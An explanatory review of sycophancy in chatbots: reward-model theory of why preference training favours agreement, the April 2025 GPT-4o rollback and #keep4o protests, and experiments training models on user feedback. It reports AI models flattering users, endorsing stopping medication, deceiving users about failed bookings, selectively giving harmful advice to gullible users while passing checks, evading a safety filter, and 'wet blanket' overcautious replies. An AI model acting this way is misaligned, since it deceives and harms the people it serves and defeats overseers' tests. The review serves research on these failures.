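The mean reward gap comes from the raters' choices in mixed pairs, because only those pairs compare agreement with correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise those choices in a "mixed-pair bias statistic". For each mixed pair, let P be the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The statistic is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has enough data, the statistic equals the mean reward gap.

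The mean reward gap is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. A pair in which agreement wins 60% of the time adds 0.41 to the total, while a pair in which it wins 1% of the time subtracts 4.6. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth advises Ruth to stop eating protein and beats a correction only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but the mean reward gap is −0.09, so corrections receive a higher reward on average.

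Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority for agreement short of unanimity. They also show that the mean reward gap can point the wrong way once training is stronger, because a few very high-scoring answers come to dominate the multipliers. The table compares three invented cases in which the original model agrees with 40% of false premises. In the last case, nine in ten corrections score 0.5 below the agreeing answers, but the tenth explains the mistake so well that it scores 2.5 above them.

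| Case | Agreement wins | Mean reward gap | Policy agrees at strength 1 | Policy agrees at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers of a kind score the same | 62% | 0.5 | 52% | 83% |
| One agreeing answer in ten is terrible | 54% | −0.09 | 47% | 75% |
| One correction in ten is excellent | 57% | 0.2 | 27% | under 0.1% |

When a few agreeing answers are terrible, the policy learns to avoid them and give the mild ones more often, so sycophancy rises even though the mean reward gap is negative. Sycophancy falls only at strengths below about 0.1, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If instead a few corrections are excellent, the policy learns to give those, and sycophancy almost disappears even though raters usually preferred agreement. How often raters prefer agreement is therefore a poor guide to how training will change sycophancy.

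Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The bias statistic is 0.32 in favour of agreement, yet the best-fitting scores give a mean reward gap of −0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove that the bias still produces a positive gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error.

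### A penalty on agreement

Retraining the raters may be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. On questions with a false premise, the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that agrees. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

ln(m₁/m₀) / strength

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example where all agreeing answers score 0.5 more, the penalty is 0.5 at any strength, and the policy goes back to agreeing with 40% of false premises. In the case with a few terrible agreeing answers, the penalty is 0.30 at strength 1 and 0.38 at strength 4.

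Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the original model, this policy stays closest to what unrestricted training would have produced. It keeps whatever else the training taught, such as which corrections are clearest, but it does not remove the sycophancy the model started with. To get Ruth's chatbot to agree with fewer than 40% of false premises, a developer would need a larger penalty or a less sycophantic starting model.

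The exact penalty differs from question to question, so calculating it would take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all false premises, which can be right on average but wrong for many questions. Suppose agreement has an advantage of 1 point on half the questions and none on the rest. At strength 1, a shared penalty of about 0.5 keeps the average rate of agreement at 40%, but the policy agrees with 52% of the false premises in the first half and 28% in the second.

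To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know during training which premises are false and which answers agree with them. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can go along with a mistake without endorsing it outright. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. For instance, a chatbot might stop telling Ruth that she is right and instead give her tips for keeping muscle from turning into fat.

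Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the answers could tell the kinds apart just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the middle of the network onwards. A detector that looks for one internal pattern might therefore miss sycophancy that arises in another way, even when the answers look much the same.

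Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. That result supports the idea of penalizing agreement, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF better than a cruder one.

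### Measurements on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from the same model told to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

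The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply than when she suggested an answer. Correcting answers scored higher on most questions. This fits the regression by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, and counts against the view that raters simply like being agreed with.

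The 30 to 40% may be too high or too low an estimate of the preference for agreement itself. The instruction to support the user also barred the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, and they note that the reward models may have been responding to style. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, so the chatbot has no factual mistake to correct.

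Users might also disagree with the researchers about which answers are sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main approaches to measuring sycophancy and criticised current research for not examining how people perceive the answers. Someone who reads a gentle correction as agreement, or brisk agreement as indifference, would sort the answers differently from the researchers.

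Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N selection to test whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They drew new drafts from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of drafts rose, sycophancy became more common on questions where the reward had favoured agreement and rarer on the others. This matches the theory, but the test was fairly easy because they used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the drafts. Still, the direction of the gaps also held for answers from another model that nobody had told to agree or disagree.

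Best-of-N selection can amplify even a tiny bias, because it uses only the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scored 0.01 above every correction, a model that agreed 40% of the time would agree 64% of the time when the best of two drafts was selected, and 87% of the time with four. The same gap would make almost no difference in RLHF at ordinary optimisation strengths. A reward model that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other.

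A public model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic across all the questions than the version it was trained from. This can happen even when the reward favours correction on most questions, because a minority that strongly favour agreement can outweigh the rest. Suppose agreement has an advantage of 1 point on 40% of questions and a disadvantage of 0.25 on the other 60%. At strength 4, a model that began by agreeing 40% of the time on both groups would agree 97% of the time on the first group and 20% on the second, or 51% overall. The increase may also have another source, since the public model's training may not have used any of the reward models that Shapira and colleagues measured.

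### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for a bias towards agreement. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder or more supportive, even though she knows the user is wrong. Or she may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches her own belief. Both cases look the same in the comparisons but call for different remedies. A kind rater needs clearer instructions about what to reward, whereas a mistaken one needs better information.

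If shared mistakes matter, the choice of raters should matter too. Suppose that one rater in five believes that muscle turns into fat. Those who believe it choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and the others choose it 40% of the time. When a randomly chosen rater judges the answers to Ruth's question, agreement wins 48% of the time, so the reward slightly favours correction. When people who share her belief ask the question and rate the answers themselves, agreement wins 80% of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.4. At strength 1, a model that began by agreeing with 40% of false premises would fall to 38% with randomly chosen raters and rise to 73% with raters who share the belief.

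Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot users do this when they give thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI collects. Nobody has tested the conjecture yet, but a developer could do so fairly simply by having one group rate answers to their own questions and a second group rate the same answers, then training a reward model on each set of ratings.

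Crowd-workers in the 2023 study made mistakes on hard misconceptions, which is a reason not to expect too much from independent raters. If a mistake is common, many raters will share it, and others may come to believe it after reading a persuasive answer. Having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers would help most with unusual mistakes, which a random rater is unlikely to share.

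### Sycophancy before any comparisons

Raters' choices can't explain sycophancy that exists before a model learns from them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. The earliest versions, called base models, had only learned to predict text. Developers then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. In some families, they next used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to fit comparisons without a separate reward model.

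The researchers added claims such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, and even the base models moved towards B. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training rarely changed how models ranked such sources. A model that is unsure has good reason to treat an expert's opinion as evidence, so moving towards a professor's answer isn't necessarily sycophantic.

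When the user objected to an answer by writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave up correct answers more often. The final versions abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user proposed a different answer, most of these models gave in about as often whether their confidence was high or low. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing the evidence would give up its highest-confidence answers less often.

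Training on comparisons did not always make the models give in more. In the Tülu-3 family, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave in the most, and training on comparisons then reduced the tendency. In the OLMo-2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. Shapira and colleagues' condition allows for both results, since comparisons can favour agreement or correction. It does not explain how imitating example conversations taught Tülu-3 to give in, because that stage used no reward.

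Yao and colleagues mainly studied small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked only at the letter each model chose, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Still, their results fit a broader pattern. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) report that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and how developers train the model. Paid raters' comparisons can amplify sycophancy, but removing every biased comparison would not eliminate it.

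### Whether more comparisons could cure it

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because the problem is the kind of question developers ask raters. When a rater decides which of two answers is better, she weighs accuracy, tone, detail and much else, all of which depend on the context, but her choice records only the overall result. Cheng argues that agreement with the user is correlated with perceived quality and is simple enough for a reward model to pick up from these choices, so the model learns to reward agreement.

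Cheng is right about data from raters whose bias doesn't change, because that bias is a systematic error. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited comparisons, and training can still increase sycophancy under that assumption.

But the condition also shows that comparisons can favour correction. If raters chose the correction in 62% of mixed pairs, training at strength 4 would reduce agreement with false premises from 40% to 8%. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues measured were trained on human comparisons, and they favoured correction on most questions. The general claim is therefore too strong, because preference data can reduce sycophancy if the raters know the facts and care enough about them. A developer can change both by choosing or informing the raters.

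Cheng proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better, arguing that errors, unlike preferences, are separate and checkable. The main example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Cheng claims that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, is less sycophantic than other models, but the cited results from Sharma and colleagues don't support this. GPT-4 was the most resistant to users' suggestions, and when users questioned its answers it admitted to a mistake 42% of the time, compared with 98% for Claude 1.3. Claude 2's reward model had also learned what was helpful from human comparisons, so Claude was not a clean test of Cheng's proposal.

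Asking raters to mark errors might still help when a rater knows that muscle can't turn into fat but prefers the kinder answer, because it directs her attention to accuracy. It would do little for a rater who shares Ruth's belief, since she would mark the correction as the mistake. Cheng accepts that this method may not work for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, and would still learn those from preferences. Excessive praise for a mediocre poem may contain no false statement to mark, so that kind of sycophancy would remain in the training that still relies on comparisons.

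## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who were judging the answers to their own questions.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Its release notes, which the technology site BGR reprinted, mentioned "subtle changes" to how the model responded. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that the model was not behaving as the company had expected. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24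 hours.

By then users had posted many examples. One Reddit user said they told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on this case. Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". People share the worst replies they get, so these examples can't show how common such replies were. But OpenAI itself wrote that the update, besides flattering users, could fuel anger, validate doubts and urge impulsive actions.

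### A reward from thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers, and the weight of each reward affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and used more recent training data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed users' ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, because such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

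An invented example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. Ruth shows ChatGPT a mediocre poem. The primary reward scores an honest comment 0.5 higher than a flattering one, but the thumbs reward scores the flattering comment 1 point higher. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest comment still scores higher, by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If they make up two fifths, the flattering comment scores higher by 0.1. Suppose the model flatters Ruth 40% of the time before training, and is then trained at strength 4 under the idealised form of RLHF described earlier. With the primary reward alone, it would flatter her 8% of the time. This would rise to 23% with thumbs at a fifth of the reward, and to 50% with thumbs at two fifths.

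Thumbs ratings are still informative. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But Ruth is unlikely to give one to a comment that calls her poem brilliant, because she won't think anything went wrong. She is also rating an answer to her own prompt, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy in that situation.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but neither post includes an experiment that would confirm it, such as retraining the same model without the thumbs reward. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

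Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than from what the model learned from ratings. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the rollback. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes both versions. The first included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the second included an instruction to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. Georgetown Law also cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

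The rollback also left some sycophancy in place. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first arrived with the April update, it cannot have caused GG's sycophancy.

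### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update before releasing it. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its published rules for the model's behaviour already prohibited it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

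The company also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI uses these tests to compare thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use each version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers produced many candidates for the update and tested a handful on users. A version called HH performed best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

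A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. If users rate flattery too highly during training, they will probably do so in the test as well, and a larger test would only measure their approval more precisely. Return visits also favoured HH, so they did not provide an independent check. This poses a problem for the proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to infer what people value from when they come back, though their method uses the timing of visits over a long period rather than a daily count.

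Some staff did notice something. OpenAI asks experienced testers to talk to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

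Both accounts may be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a formal test result. In both, OpenAI then had to choose between its testers' impressions and its users' approval, and it released the update because users had liked it. It later said that this was the wrong decision and that interpreting feedback correctly was its responsibility.

Users began complaining almost as soon as everyone had the update. The complaints may have come from different people than those who had liked the update, since users who post about ChatGPT on social media are not typical of the hundreds of millions who use it. But some people probably changed their minds. Goldman had asked ChatGPT about ideas for an outline, and it called her material "amazing" and praised her "great instincts". She writes that this felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea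 was second-rate. Praise that everyone gets for everything carries no information, but a user can't tell from a single flattering answer whether ChatGPT praises everything. To find out, she has to try a bad idea or see what ChatGPT told other people about theirs.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. This time users protested the loss of the flattering model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The protesters wanted other versions of a model that many of them had used for a year or more, not the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

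Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user called losing the model without notice a huge blow to a creative business. Others wrote about grieving for a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people perform for an audience on social media and may exaggerate.

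The protest lasted much longer than those nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used the language model GPT-4o mini to classify them. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and Wu counted up to two reasons per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
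|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

These posts came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. A petition to bring the model back had almost 21,000 signatures when TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) covered the retirement. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people. It may also understate how many would have liked to use the model, because free users had lost access to it and everyone else had to select it over the default.

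### Whether a protest counts as an endorsement

In some ways, the protests meet the standard for an endorsed preference much better than a thumbs-up does. People wrote their posts away from the conversations they were defending, and many gave reasons. They had tried the replacement and could compare it with GPT-4o. Some kept arguing for months, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some made their own substitutes. If Ruth's wish to delete an app counts as evidence against her scrolling, it seems unfair to ignore users who work just as hard to keep a model.

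The effort could instead reflect dependence. A smoker who drives across town at midnight for cigarettes also makes an effort. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief caused by attachment, not a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. It cites a researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. On this view, treating the protest as an endorsement would be circular, because the same rewards that made the model flattering would also have led users to defend it.

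Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to ChatGPT more often, so the finding doesn't show that using the chatbot harmed them.

The interpretation in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* rests on earlier research about companion chatbots and does not fit everyone in the protest. Someone who used GPT-4o for creative work and found its successor worse was judging what the models could do. Attachment alone is also a poor reason to dismiss a preference, because people grow attached to friends and places through experience too, and we still accept that they value them. The case for dismissing a preference is stronger when the attachment depends on a false belief. A user who trusted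 GPT-4o's praise of her business plan might defend the model less warmly after learning that it praised nearly every plan.

Some of the protest also concerned the right to choose. Lai found that 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" mentioned rights, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In Wu's larger collection, about a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason. A person can object to a company taking away her choice of model without believing that the model was good for her, just as a smoker who is trying to quit can oppose a ban on cigarettes.

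The protests are therefore good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o on reflection, but weaker evidence that they valued its sycophancy. The protesters were defending the whole model, including its warmth, style and usefulness for their work, so their demand to keep it doesn't show which parts they would keep if they could choose separately. Ruth might want a chatbot that is warm about her poem and still tells her the second verse doesn't work. To find out, researchers could let protesters use both GPT-4o and an equally warm model that corrects their mistakes, without telling them which is which, and ask them some weeks later which they would keep.

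### What OpenAI changed

After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give its testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That would address the error more directly than another test, because a user who has followed bad advice may no longer be satisfied with it. However, OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction over time.

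Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when someone would notice. A release test could miss the remaining sycophancy. Commercial pressure also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

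OpenAI also now lets users pick a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. It said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A setting is a better record of what someone wants than a thumbs-up because they choose it before they see a particular answer, much as Allcott and colleagues' participants chose their time limits in advance. The setting helps only if the friendly style is as honest as the others.

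### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, claims significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collates benchmark results, gives prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering (lower is better). A companion table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists a fall in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users for the standard version. Measuring sycophancy in live conversations provides a signal that the A/B test in April lacked.

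Outside researchers have also found improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers found that it did much better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These tests covered people in distress, so they are weaker evidence about whether the model would praise a bad poem. They are a year old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since.

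The newer results come mainly from the companies. *Protecting well being of users* reports that Anthropic's 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than its earlier Opus 4.1 on a measure that combines sycophancy with encouraging users' delusions. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only sycophancy could miss this side effect. A chatbot that called every poem mediocre would never flatter Ruth, but it would be no more useful to her than one that called every poem brilliant.

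OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra, then the company's most capable broadly released model, handles emotional reliance among users under 18 better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy, but a chatbot could discourage such reliance and still agree with a teenager who is wrong. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases and warns that the scores do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

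These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each compares a developer's new models with its own older ones. A model may also behave differently in the app than in a test, because a system prompt and the memory of earlier conversations can affect its answers. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases in April 2025, so a test that starts every conversation afresh could miss part of the problem.

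## Chatbots trained directly on their users' reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up ratings. Researchers can isolate such an effect by rewarding a chatbot for one kind of reaction and comparing it with a version trained without that reward. Most of these experiments measure what holds people's attention or wins their approval, and few measure whether people were glad of it afterwards.

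### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai is an app whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make those conversations longer and bring more users back. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland. They left this model unchanged and trained a separate reward model on records of past conversations. The app then sent the user whichever of four draft replies the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection.

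The simplest reward counted a reply as good if the user wrote back and as bad if the conversation ended there. Suppose Ruth is chatting at eleven at night. If the chatbot wishes her good night, she will probably stop, so the reward model learns to score good-night wishes low. A question about her day scores higher because it keeps her up chatting.

In a second version, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. In a third, a reply counted as good only if the user continued the conversation and did not ask for another reply. The researchers compared each version with unselected replies over 30 days, using separate groups of new users.

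| A reply counts as good if the user | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding the chatbot when users wrote back lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back a month later. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two is less certain than it looks. Still, it suggests that training for replies can prolong a conversation without giving people much reason to return.

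The gains in retention grew over the 30 days, which counts against novelty as the explanation, but habit could produce the same pattern. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stay longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and never asked users later whether they were glad they had spent the time. Their closest measure was a star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they carried little information. Users also gave them during the conversation, so they couldn't reflect any regret felt the next morning.

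The paper reports only relative changes, so a 30% gain could mean that the share of users still active rose from 10% to 13%, or from 1% to 1.3%. The paper also has placeholders where some results should be, so its finer comparisons may be unreliable.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Selecting from four drafts can only favour replies that the chatbot would already give. Training it on users' reactions can take it much further. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far, using simulated users because a trial with real ones would have been costly and might have been unethical. They built four settings:

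- In therapy-like conversations, users described an urge such as gambling or theft and approved of replies that supported it.
- In the booking setting, users wanted tickets, but the chatbot's booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
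- In the political setting, users approved of replies that agreed with their opinions.

A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. They repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

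The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at first it rarely did anything harmful, although it tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training on user reactions, it was encouraging gamblers, hiding the risks of smoking and claiming failed bookings had gone through. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wanted to hear that it was all right to sell medicine from her pharmacy and replace it when she won. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

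### When only a few users can be won over

Real users would often give such advice a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the others properly.

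Invented ratings show why a small share of gameable users is enough. Suppose gameable users rate harmful advice 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate harmful advice 2 and sound advice 7. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that always gives sound advice averages 6.96, and one that always gives harmful advice averages 2.14. A chatbot that gives harmful advice only to the gameable users averages 7.04, the highest possible score. The developer would see an improvement of only 0.08 points over always giving sound advice, with nothing to show that it came from giving a few people terrible advice.

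The chatbot needs some clue to a user's type, because with these ratings a harmful reply earns a higher rating on average only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds about 56%. The clue can be trivial. In one variation, gameable users differed from the others only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to use that difference. In another, the two groups opened their conversations identically, so the chatbot had to judge from what they wrote next. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

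### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. But they improved the chatbot's results on standard tests, which could have wrongly reassured a developer. The tests were poor at detecting harmful chatbots anyway. On two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, the harmful chatbots often did no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, the difference in results disappeared, since the test questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour.

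The researchers also had GPT-4o mini review each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the review. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o mini missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

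When the researchers let the chatbot reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A developer reading that reasoning would find few admissions of bad intent, though the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

The settings were artificial: no real booking tool fails every time, and people who take up smoking on a chatbot's advice don't reliably come back pleased. The researchers also wrote the gameable users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. They argue that very few such users are needed for the problem to arise. That is reasonable for the therapy setting, but the 2% result comes only from that setting. In the booking setting, every user could be deceived because none could see the error.

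### Simulated customers and voters

Models can also learn to mislead when the simulated audience isn't designed to reward misleading messages. El and Zou, whose social media results were mixed, ran the same training on sales pitches for electronic goods and on campaign messages for American congressional candidates. GPT-4o mini again played the audience, this time as customers or voters choosing between two messages. The writing models had instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the results of training on both the audience's choices and its comments.

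| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Populist language in the campaign messages also increased by about 2 percentage points for Llama and 3 for Qwen.

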